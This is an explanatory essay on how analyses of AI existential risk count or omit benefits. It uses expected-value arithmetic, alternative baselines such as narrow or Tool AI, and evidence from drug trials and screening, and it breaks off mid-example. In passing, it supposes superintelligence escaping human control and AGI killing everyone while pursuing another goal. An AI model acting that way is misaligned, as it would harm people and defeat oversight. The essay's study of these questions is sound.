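# Weighing the benefits of AI in analyses of existential risk

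## What it means to leave benefits out of a risk analysis

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes a world where everyone survives but lives under a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. Researchers who study existential risk from AI worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because people might be unable to control it.

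The same technology might cure diseases and make people far richer. A government deciding whether to allow, slow or forbid it needs some view of both the benefits and the danger, yet many published analyses discuss the danger at length and the benefits in a sentence or two. Critics have objected to this for at least ten years, and in autumn 2026 the objection is relevant to imminent decisions. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants superintelligence prohibited, notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026) that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for "pacing" AI development, and that a British MP introduced a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence outright.

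### Hazard rates and expected value

Analysts can calculate a risk that lasts for years from its hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Summing the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the event happens during the period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

If the hazard is 1% a year for 40 years, H is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, and the probability of catastrophe within that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. This is below 40% because each year's 1% applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The difference hardly matters over a short period, but over 200 years adding the yearly risks would give an impossible 200%, while the formula gives 86%.

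The formula can also convert a total probability into a yearly hazard. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10% if governments do not regulate it strongly. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.105, or roughly 0.35% a year if the hazard stays constant, which it probably would not. Most of the danger might fall in the few years around the first superintelligent system, and then the yearly average would be a poor guide to when precautions matter most.

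Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A bet that pays £100 with probability 0.9 and costs £500 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of 90 − 50 = £40. Someone who counts only the £500 correctly calculates an expected loss of £50 but leaves out the expected gain of £90, and will sensibly refuse the bet or look for ways to make the loss less likely. Critics complain that much writing on AI risk likewise counts only the possible losses.

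### What a typical risk analysis does

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, is a clear example of the usual form. They first argue that AI could lead to disaster because people may be unable to restrain a system more intelligent than they are, and may fail to give it goals that match their own. They then find no scientific consensus on the probability of disaster, but general agreement that it is above zero, which they think is enough to act on given the size of the harm. They conclude that states have a legal duty to regulate AI, which they derive from the right to life and the precautionary principle (the rule that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying prevention where harm may be grave and irreversible).

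The abstract acknowledges AI's "enormous promise" in one clause, and the introduction opens with a couple of sentences on the benefits. The table of contents lists a subsection on precaution and cost-benefit analysis, but no heading for the benefits themselves.

Other analysts have also estimated the probability of disaster, and New Humanist collects several estimates besides Hinton's. A 2023 survey of AI experts found a median estimate of 5% that superintelligence, if anyone achieves it, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives 10–25% for AI going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". These figures are hard to compare because they do not describe the same event over the same period. More importantly, they do not measure how much good AI would do if disaster were avoided, which could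 range from slightly better office software to an end to cancer.

Some critics question the risk estimates themselves. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of catastrophe, calls for closer scrutiny of the supposed pathways to disaster and of the mathematics behind precise-looking figures. This objection is separate from the omission of benefits, because an analyst could fully meet it with a well-founded risk estimate of 10% and still have counted no benefits.

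### The complaint and the first reply

The best-known early version came from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who wrote in a 2016 article for *MIT Technology Review* that "doom-and-gloom predictions often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI". He gave fewer medical errors and fewer car accidents as examples. His main claim, however, was that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat, which he supported with his own survey. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of 80 respondents, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never.

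Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of their article concerns the survey, which had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. On benefits, they pointed out that Bostrom, Etzioni's main target, had predicted that success in controlling AI would lead to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment", meaning the resources of the reachable universe. They also thought the complaint was nonsense, since nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. Etzioni published a response in which he apologised for having quoted an insult to Bostrom and said that differences remained, but he did not return to the benefits.

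The analogy is part of a larger argument that people worry about the risk because they want the benefits. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell called the complaint "precisely backwards". Without potential benefits, nobody would do AI research and there would be no danger; and if people fail to reduce the risks, there will be no benefits either. He cited the history of nuclear power as evidence. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries gave it up or planned to, and the net capacity added each year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of what it had been just before Chernobyl. Amodei makes the same argument about his own company in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he says he concentrates on the risks because he sees them as the only obstacle to a very good future.

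This seems to answer Etzioni completely for an engineer whose job is to prevent meltdowns, because the price of electricity has no bearing on how a reactor core overheats. But whoever decides whether to build the power station does need to know that price. Analyses of AI risk often begin by studying how things could go wrong, as the engineer does, and end by advising on whether to build. Miotti's call for a prohibition is advice on whether to build.

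Russell's second point has a similar limit. A catastrophe that kills everyone destroys all the benefits, but a 10% chance of one leaves a 90% chance of having them, and a decision-maker has to weigh both probabilities. The history of nuclear power also supports both sides of the argument, because some electricity went ungenerated as a result of how people reacted to the accidents.

Amodei also talks mostly about risk because he thinks effort spent there changes more. He expects the basic development of AI, and many of its benefits, to come about almost regardless of what he says, unless the risks derail everything. This is a persuasive reason for a researcher to work on risk, but Amodei is assuming that the technology is coming anyway, and a government considering a ban or a long delay cannot assume that.

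Both camps were less one-sided in those years than the exchange suggests. In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than 150 others, including Russell and many other AI researchers, signed an open letter on research priorities for AI. They wrote that eradicating disease and poverty was "not unfathomable", and asked for research on how to reap the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. The physicist Max Tegmark circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people, such as Etzioni, who felt that one-sided press coverage was maligning their field.

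### Later versions of the complaint

The tone had hardened by 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen promised in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI would not destroy the world "and in fact may save it". The benefits he listed included curing all diseases. Rachel Shin reported in Fortune (2023) that he wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen expects vastly more from AI than the safer roads Etzioni cites. He also holds that people own and control AI as they do any other technology. A reader who accepts this has no reason to fear losing control of AI, and so has little to weigh against the benefits. The essay therefore does not help readers who think the risk is real and want to know whether the benefits justify it.

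An older argument treats the benefits of AI as a reduction in other dangers. In *Accelerating AI*, the legal scholar John McGinnis (2010) urged governments to support "friendly" AI, partly so that it would arrive before more dangerous kinds. He added that faster progress in AI would help people analyse the risks and benefits of other accelerating technologies, such as nanotechnology and biotechnology. He thought that giving up AI was infeasible and likely to strengthen the worst governments. The benefit of managing other technologies better is hard to justify leaving out of a risk analysis because it can be measured in the same units as the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that other technologies carry a 6% chance of existential catastrophe this century and that advanced AI would halve it to 3%. If AI itself carried a 2% chance, it would still lower the total from 6% to about 5%.

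The unnamed critic in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* invites readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and see how much more plausible the claim becomes. For example, AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help others develop vaccines against it. The example is good, but the substitution is weaker as a general argument. The same system might be able to do both, so a risk analysis has to include the chance of rescue alongside the chance of disaster rather than replace one with the other.

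### Three charges that critics run together

In *Free AI* (2026), a column on the conservative American site PJ Media, the writer Alex Epstein says of AI's opponents that "they deny the huge benefits of something", and he also accuses them of exaggerating the hazards. Such complaints usually combine several accusations. An analyst may have failed to mention the benefits, mentioned them without weighing them, or weighed them wrongly. These accusations are worth separating because evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

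The easiest criticism of risk analyses to check is that they don't mention AI's benefits. This is true of the most famous text in the field, the one-sentence statement of May 2023 quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Its signatories asked the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. One sentence has little room for anything else, although this one does compare AI with two things that nobody wants for their own sake. The criticism is mostly wrong about the wider literature. Bostrom's book, the 2015 letter and the law professors' article all mention AI's possible benefits.

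An author can mention the benefits of AI without weighing them. A rough test is to remove every sentence about benefits and see whether the conclusion changes. The argument in Druzin and colleagues' abstract would stay the same. In *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, Arena accuses writers on risk in general of paying lip service to benefits that they leave ill-defined. Even careful authors can invite this criticism by discussing benefits and risks separately. Amodei described the benefits in one essay and then mapped the risks in another, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which leaves the reader to put the two together.

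Etzioni's phrase "fail to consider" could mean either not mentioning the benefits or not weighing them against the risk, and this ambiguity may be why the 2016 exchange settled so little. Dafoe and Russell showed that Bostrom had mentioned the benefits, but not that he had weighed them against the risk in deciding what to do. Bostrom later attempted this in a 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence.

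The charge that an analysis weighs benefits wrongly is the hardest to prove, since it requires an estimate to compare with, and it can be made against both camps. A common fault is to credit the benefits to the wrong kind of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into those who expect one power to dominate the world through AI, those who expect extinction or permanent disempowerment, and those who expect AI to replace much human work without overturning civilisation. It has a heading for economic and scientific benefits only under the third group. Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, makes a similar division in his call for a ban, where ordinary AI serves science, defence and the economy and superintelligence brings the danger. A ban would give up little if he is right, but a great deal if the largest benefits would come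 only from superintelligence, and in that case his division has hidden the loss.

The critics of caution make the opposite mistake. Epstein's examples are teachers who spend less time grading and nurses who fill in fewer forms, which existing or modestly better systems could presumably manage. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to a proposed ban on AI research because the technology already delivers significant health and productivity benefits. Those benefits are a strong reason to keep current systems, but they don't measure what more powerful systems would add.

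### One risk, two answers

The size of that addition can determine whether building advanced AI is worth the risk. In this example, the future without advanced AI is worth 1, an existential catastrophe is worth 0, and building advanced AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. The decision-maker goes by expected value, though some people reject this procedure and hold that the risk must be negligible before anyone counts benefits. The two lines below use invented percentages for the benefits. In the first, AI that goes well makes the future 2% better, roughly in the spirit of Etzioni's safer roads and hospitals. In the second, it makes the future 50% better, which is closer to Andreessen's hopes.

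Small benefits: 0.9 × 1.02 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.918, which is less than 1, so do not build.

Large benefits: 0.9 × 1.50 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.35, which is more than 1, so build.

The answer changes when the improvement reaches about 11%, because 1 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.11. If the world without advanced AI had a 5% existential risk, its expected value would fall to 0.95, and an improvement of about 6% would be enough to change the answer.

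## Estimating the benefits against a world without advanced AI

The benefit of advanced AI is the difference between a future with it and a baseline future without it, so an analyst has to describe both. An analyst who assumes the baseline is safe will see any risk from AI as unnecessary, while one who assumes it has no further progress will credit AI with cures that ordinary medicine would have found anyway.

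Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a world without superintelligence is not a safe baseline. If humanity forgoes superintelligence, he writes, existential risks from other technologies remain and 170,000 people still die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, where the patient may die on the operating table but will die without the operation, rather than to Russian roulette, which some writers use as the comparison and which a sensible person declines to play.

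The number measures the size of the problem, but AI would not necessarily save all those people. Some die of diseases that doctors elsewhere can already treat. Amodei points out that many existing treatments have not reached everyone who needs them, and that income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with $75,000 in the United States. He is less confident that AI can fix these inequalities than that it can invent new medicines, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to solve with intelligence than technical problems are.

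Counting deaths also has a technical flaw, because a person cured of cancer at 70 still dies of something else later, so years of life gained are a better unit. Bostrom starts from a world life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30, and rounds the difference to 40 remaining years for the average person. This is slightly low, since people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood, but it is close enough for comparing large effects.

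### Four possible baselines

If humanity never builds advanced AI, everything AI would have added is lost, but ordinary progress continues. Amodei reports that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades and that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half. An analyst who uses this baseline should therefore assume that life expectancy will rise even without advanced AI. Bostrom explores such scenarios after presenting his simplest model.

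If humanity builds the same AI later, most of the benefits will still arrive. Building it now adds only the benefits people would otherwise miss during the wait. Those who die before it arrives would miss all of them, while those who survive would miss a few better years. If the proposal under debate is a ten-year delay, an analyst who compares building now with never building will greatly overstate the benefits lost.

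Slower development delays near benefits, such as better diagnosis, much less than distant and more speculative ones. If every stage of progress takes twice as long, a benefit due in two years comes two years late, and one due in fifteen years comes fifteen years late.

Under the last baseline, people build narrow AI (systems for limited purposes, such as reading scans or predicting protein structures) and stop there. Using this baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether to build superintelligence. In the earlier example with large benefits, superintelligence that went well raised the value of the future from 1 to 1.5, and the 10% risk of catastrophe reduced the expected value of building it to 1.35. The table compares this with a world where narrow AI provides part of the improvement at no existential risk.

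| Share of the improvement that narrow AI supplies | Value of the baseline | Benefit left for superintelligence | Build, at an expected value of 1.35? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Half | 1.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 70% | 1.35 | 0.15 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 1.40 | 0.10 | No |

Superintelligence is equally good in every row, but the alternative improves. Once narrow AI supplies more than 70% of the gain, the rest is too small to justify a 10% risk. The example assumes that people can stop at narrow AI. If a less careful developer would build superintelligence anyway, the baseline includes that risk too, and its value falls.

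### How much narrow AI could supply

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, last revised March 2025) argues that the share is high. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He wants humanity to stop short of AGI (AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks) and superintelligence, and to build what he calls Tool AI instead.

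In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he defines Tool AI using three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. He would forbid systems that fully combine all three. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is highly capable but narrow, so he regards it as easy to control. Systems with two of the properties need much more care, but he would allow them, including a clever general system that only answers questions. Tool AI is therefore a broader category than narrow AI, which makes it more plausible that it could deliver most of the benefits, but also that it would carry some risk.

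Aguirre argues that people have barely begun to use the AI systems they already have, and that many of the most capable scientific systems are narrow ones. In his view, nuclear physics doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist, because it has human ones who would do more with better tools. The record of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, supports his argument. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. They add that laboratory methods also show how a protein binds to other molecules, which matters for making drugs and which AlphaFold's predictions left out.

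Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases and reaching immortality will take longer without AGI, and he calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is acceptable because humanity can build AGI later, once it is demonstrably safe, and "almost everyone" would still enjoy the rewards. His actual baseline is therefore tools now and possibly superintelligence later, and "almost everyone" excludes the people who die in between.

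How much people would lose without advanced AI depends mainly on whether it would have led to treatments for ageing. In Bostrom's main case, superintelligence develops treatments that keep everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. This gives a life expectancy of about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. He also considers a case where ageing somehow remains untreated and people live another 60 years on average, rather than the 40 they would have without superintelligence. The gain is 1,360 years in the first case and 20 in the second. Tools that cured most diseases but didn't treat ageing might therefore provide nearly all the benefits in a list of illnesses cured, but under 2% of the years gained in Bostrom's main case.

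That is a serious objection to the phrase "almost everything", but it assumes that human scientists with good tools cannot stop ageing. Bostrom stipulates that superintelligence can do so, but does not show that it is necessary. If scientists can also stop ageing, but more slowly, the loss again comes from delay, and it falls mostly on people who are already old.

Tool AI would also bring dangers. Aguirre lists help with chemical weapons, mass fraud and personalised manipulation, and his answer to whether people could manage such tools is "a clear...maybe". On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he calls for legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation. An analyst who uses his baseline should include some risk in it and should not assume that today's lightly regulated systems already have these controls.

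### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains why AI that is more than a tool might speed up medicine. The "powerful AI" he imagines is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works on its own for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after it is first built.

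Biologists often doubt that AI can do so much, because they think it can analyse their data but cannot produce better data. Amodei replies that they are picturing a tool, whereas he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, directs robots or human assistants to carry them out, and invents new methods of measurement. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounts for over half of all progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if many more brilliant researchers were at work.

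He offers several reasons for believing that a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Large budgets do not seem essential, because successful projects often began as poorly funded afterthoughts. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on each other, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

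This is reasonable evidence that more talent would help, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. CRISPR looks overdue because everyone now knows which of the thousands of odd facts about bacteria was worth pursuing. Scientists who make several great discoveries may also owe some of their success to the laboratories and money that the first one brought them. Amodei himself says the tenfold figure is a guess.

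He expects several things to limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells grow and animals age at their own speed. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them, and more intelligence would not replace a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and legal rules limit what anyone may do, and physical laws cannot be broken. Because some experiments must wait for the results of others, he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

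Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at Aguirre's institute, gives the same obstacles much more weight. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back a cure for cancer more than a shortage of intelligence does. Both could accept the same list of obstacles, but they disagree about how many a very capable researcher could get around within ten years.

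Amodei's individual predictions vary in how well they follow from the trends he cites. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more, and notes that a steady fall of 2% a year would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. But at 2% a year, deaths fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100. A 95% cut would take almost 150 years, so his cancer forecast requires more than a century of progress in ten years.

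Doubling the human lifespan to about 150 is a bigger leap. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, mostly because fewer children died, and further cuts in child mortality can't produce another doubling. Amodei knows this, and relies on a general expectation that long trends continue by new means. He also cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. In a footnote he adds that people might achieve the doubling within the decade without yet knowing it, which would make the forecast hard to check.

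His main prediction also includes a baseline, the discoveries human scientists would have made by 2100 without AI. If AI delivers those discoveries, its benefit is that the cures come several decades sooner. That could save the lives of billions of people now alive, but it would do much less for people born in the 22nd century, who would have had the cures anyway.

### Whether clinical trials would slow it down

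New drugs must go through human trials, which often take years. Amodei attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug prolongs life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need large trials to tell whether it helps. A drug that works very well shows its effect quickly, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. He therefore allows about a year per drug.

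In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo replies that he confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to take its course.

Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Scientists can test drugs for it on a rat model so reliable that 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% for drugs in general, but only two candidates remain in late-stage development. The trials have to show that patients break fewer bones, and because fractures are rare, they need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

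This shows that a high chance of success does not guarantee a quick trial, but it does not fully answer Amodei's argument, which depends on how well the drug works. Suppose that 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year, and that researchers follow 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 without it for a year. They expect 20 fractures in the untreated group. If the drug prevents 30% of fractures, they expect 14 in the treated group, a difference that chance could easily produce. If it prevents 95%, they expect one, and a year is enough to show that the drug works. Very effective drugs can therefore have short trials if untreated patients fall ill soon.

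Ageing does not meet that condition. Healthy 50-year-olds seldom die within a year, so a trial that measures survival would take a long time to show that even a perfect drug works. Teslo expects such trials to follow large numbers of people for decades. A biological marker that reliably predicts later health would allow shorter trials, and Amodei also names good markers of ageing as probably the most important need. AI might find one, but regulators would still have to accept it. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as such a marker for osteoporosis, which was slowed by scattered data, weak funding and slow procedure rather than a lack of scientific ability.

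The length of trials matters so much because researchers learn from one round before they start the next. In ten years, they could complete up to ten rounds of one-year trials but only one round of seven-year trials. Running thousands of trials side by side produces more medicines but does not shorten that sequence. Teslo adds that AI systems would need data from early human trials to design better drugs, so slow trials would also delay the design stage. She recommends copying Australia, where researchers can start most early trials after getting an ethics committee's approval and notifying the regulator. By her informal estimate, patients there get their first doses about twice as fast as in the United States. A government could make this change without superintelligence, and the time saved would then belong in the baseline.

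### From research effort to economic growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument from biology to technology as a whole. They expect AI able to replace human researchers to drive a century of progress in less than a decade, and they support this with a formula that economists use for the production of ideas:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Dividing by A^2.4 accounts for new ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

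To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year to offset ideas getting harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years, for a total increase of about 620-fold. The number of human researchers grows by only about 4% a year. In the paper's conservative scenario, however, AI research effort grows fivefold every year after it matches the human total, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The formula then gives more than three hundred years' worth of progress in that decade. Even if AI research effort grew far more slowly, it would still produce a century's worth.

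The same formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of Aguirre's alternative. If tools let every human scientist do three times as much, progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.75, or about 2.3. If tools let them do ten times as much, the factor is about 5.6. This large benefit doesn't require artificial scientists, but it would fade as ideas got harder to find unless the tools kept improving.

The formula includes only thinking, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that experiments, equipment and physical labour will slow progress. They still expect a century's worth of progress in a decade, partly because overall progress is an average across many fields. That is a fair defence of their claim about technology in general, but it matters less to someone who cares mainly about health. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to accelerate most in fields such as mathematics and computer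 science, and less in drug development. A century's worth of average progress could therefore include several centuries' worth of progress in mathematics but only two decades' worth in medicine.

Economists disagree even more widely when they forecast growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Human labour has always limited growth because people can manufacture more machines but not more workers. Once computers and robots can replace workers entirely, building more of these machines can expand the economy, and output could eventually grow as fast as computing power, at 20–30% a year. At 25% a year, the economy would be about nine times as large after a decade. The forecast assumes that energy and other hardware do not run short.

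By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over or assist in that time, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of roughly 14%. The share is small because many tasks are beyond the AI he considers, and companies would not find it worthwhile to automate many of the others so soon.

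The forecasts differ mostly because they describe different kinds of AI. Acemoglu considers AI that improves some existing tasks and leaves the rest to people, and he does not count new scientific discoveries that AI might make. Growiec and Prettner explain that this reasoning fails if AI also speeds up research or can do all cognitive work. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore most useful for the baseline with limited AI, where it suggests modest gains, though the AI of 2026 is already more capable than the systems he had evidence about. It is a poor guide to the benefits of superintelligence. Growth of 25% a year is likewise not a reasonable estimate of the benefits of AI that only helps people at work.

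Larger output does not always benefit people. Growiec and Prettner stress that people gain from full automation only if the AI pursues goals compatible with human flourishing. An economy of machines that build more machines could grow very fast without providing anything for people.

### Benefits that researchers have measured

Narrow AI has already produced results that do not depend on forecasts. One of the best trials is MASAI, in which Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists examined each scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, a program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only the highest-risk scans went to two radiologists while the rest went to one.

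Radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 among women screened without AI, and the number of readings fell by 44%. False alarms hardly increased. In 2026 the researchers reported how many women developed cancer between screenings, a measure of how many dangerous tumours screening missed. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. This established that AI-supported screening was no worse, but the difference could have been due to chance.

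In the trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented at most about 0.2 per 1,000 from appearing in the following two years. Some of the additional tumours would have become dangerous later, and others might never have done harm. The trial has not shown how many lives AI saves. It does show that AI saves radiologists a lot of time under real conditions, but because the system is narrow, this benefit belongs in the baseline rather than in the case for superintelligence.

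There is less evidence on AI-designed drugs. ACCC's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* (2024) cites a success rate of 80–90% in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, compared with 40–65% for drugs discovered by traditional methods. If about 85% of drugs passed phase 1 instead of 52%, and success rates in later phases stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from Teslo's 10% to about 16%, a valuable improvement. But phase 1 does not establish that a drug works. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that only about 40% of a small number of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 2, about the same rate as for ordinary drugs. The comparison was also not randomised, so AI companies may have chosen easier targets.

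A later trial, reported in 2025, was more encouraging. It tested rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed with AI for a disease that scars the lungs. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. With fewer than 20 patients in each group, the estimate is very uncertain, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. The trial makes it plausible that AI can help find a drug that works, but it does not test Amodei's claim that such drugs could appear ten times as often.

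Patient trials don't delay software, and companies have adopted AI quickly, so faster work should lead to more finished products sooner than in medicine. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. An analyst who treated the increase in coding as the benefit would have greatly overstated it, because people still have to decide what is worth making, check that it works and persuade others to use it.

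Sceptics can reasonably expect the same in science, where AI might produce ten times as many ideas but laboratories could test only a few more of them. The study gives some support to that view for AI that speeds up one part of a job. But Amodei's forecast is about systems that would also design the tests, direct the experiments and decide what to try next, and measuring coding assistants cannot show whether the other stages would then speed up too. Better evidence would come from timing each stage of projects that AI runs from the first idea to a treatment shown to help patients.

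## Writing good and bad scenarios together

A scenario describes how events might unfold from some starting point. Optimists and pessimists about AI usually write their scenarios separately, so each can assume whatever suits their story. An optimist may imagine AI that cures ageing but is easy to control, while a pessimist may imagine AI that outwits every government but never improves medicine. An analyst who starts both scenarios from the same point has to assume the same technology in both and explain why they turn out differently.

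### Existential hope

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) wanted to describe very good and very bad turns of events in the same terms. They saw a problem with Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which requires the loss to be permanent. If a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping, people have as much reason to prevent it as any existential catastrophe. But if humanity does eventually escape, the takeover doesn't meet Bostrom's definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value.

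For example, a free future might be worth 1, permanent life under the regime 0, and the chance of escape 10%. When the regime takes over, the expected value of the future falls from 1 to 0.1. If people then lose their last chance of escape, it falls to 0, which is a second catastrophe. If they escape instead, it rises back to 1. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a rise like this an "existential eucatastrophe", using Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". Their main example of an existential eucatastrophe is the origin of life.

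In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves describes eucatastrophes as events as good as existential catastrophes are bad. In the example, the takeover and the escape match in this sense because each changes the expected value by 0.9, even though the takeover is a 90% loss and the escape is a tenfold gain. Analysts should compare good and bad events by absolute change, because percentages of different starting values are misleading.

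The definition also depends on how likely people thought the good outcome was. In the earlier example with large benefits and a 10% risk, the expected value beforehand is 1.35, and success raises it to 1.5, a gain of only 11%. If the risk is 50%, the expected value beforehand is 0.75, and success doubles it. The resulting world is equally good either way, but only the second case looks like a eucatastrophe. So although "existential hope" is a useful name for something analysts often forget, they still have to estimate how good the outcome would be.

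### One capability, two outcomes

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) asks whether civilisation should use a technology that would greatly improve life if it worked but might end civilisation if it failed. He compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, but adds that someone who is poor, sick and unable to pay for treatment has less to lose and more to gain by playing. That player is in much the same position as Bostrom's heart patient, so the two comparisons conflict less than they seem to.

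Baum then applies the dilemma to AGI. If it had a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life, the expected population would be the same with or without it. He asks whether humanity should be indifferent, and whether it should launch AGI if the chance of doubling rose to 51% and the chance of extinction fell to 49%. Someone who only wanted to maximise the expected number of people would say yes to the second question. In another example, AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If successful AGI removed the other threats, launching it would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 50%, before counting any other benefit.

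He does not say which choice is right, because that depends on the details. But he suggests that people could make the gamble less tempting by improving life without AGI, so that AGI has less to add. For example, they could cut greenhouse gas emissions and help the world's poor.

Baum describes a line of thinking in which AGI either solves humanity's problems, like a genie that interprets every wish correctly, or kills everyone while pursuing some other goal. Both outcomes require AGI to be extremely powerful, so the sizes of the benefits and the danger tend to rise together. An analyst who estimates them separately can get the wrong answer even if both averages are right.

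In this invented example, AI progress is equally likely to stop at a modest level or to continue to superintelligence. Modest AI raises the value of the future by 2% and carries no existential risk. Superintelligence doubles the value of the future if it goes well, but has a 20% chance of reducing that value to 0.

Modest AI: 1.00 × 1.02 = 1.02.

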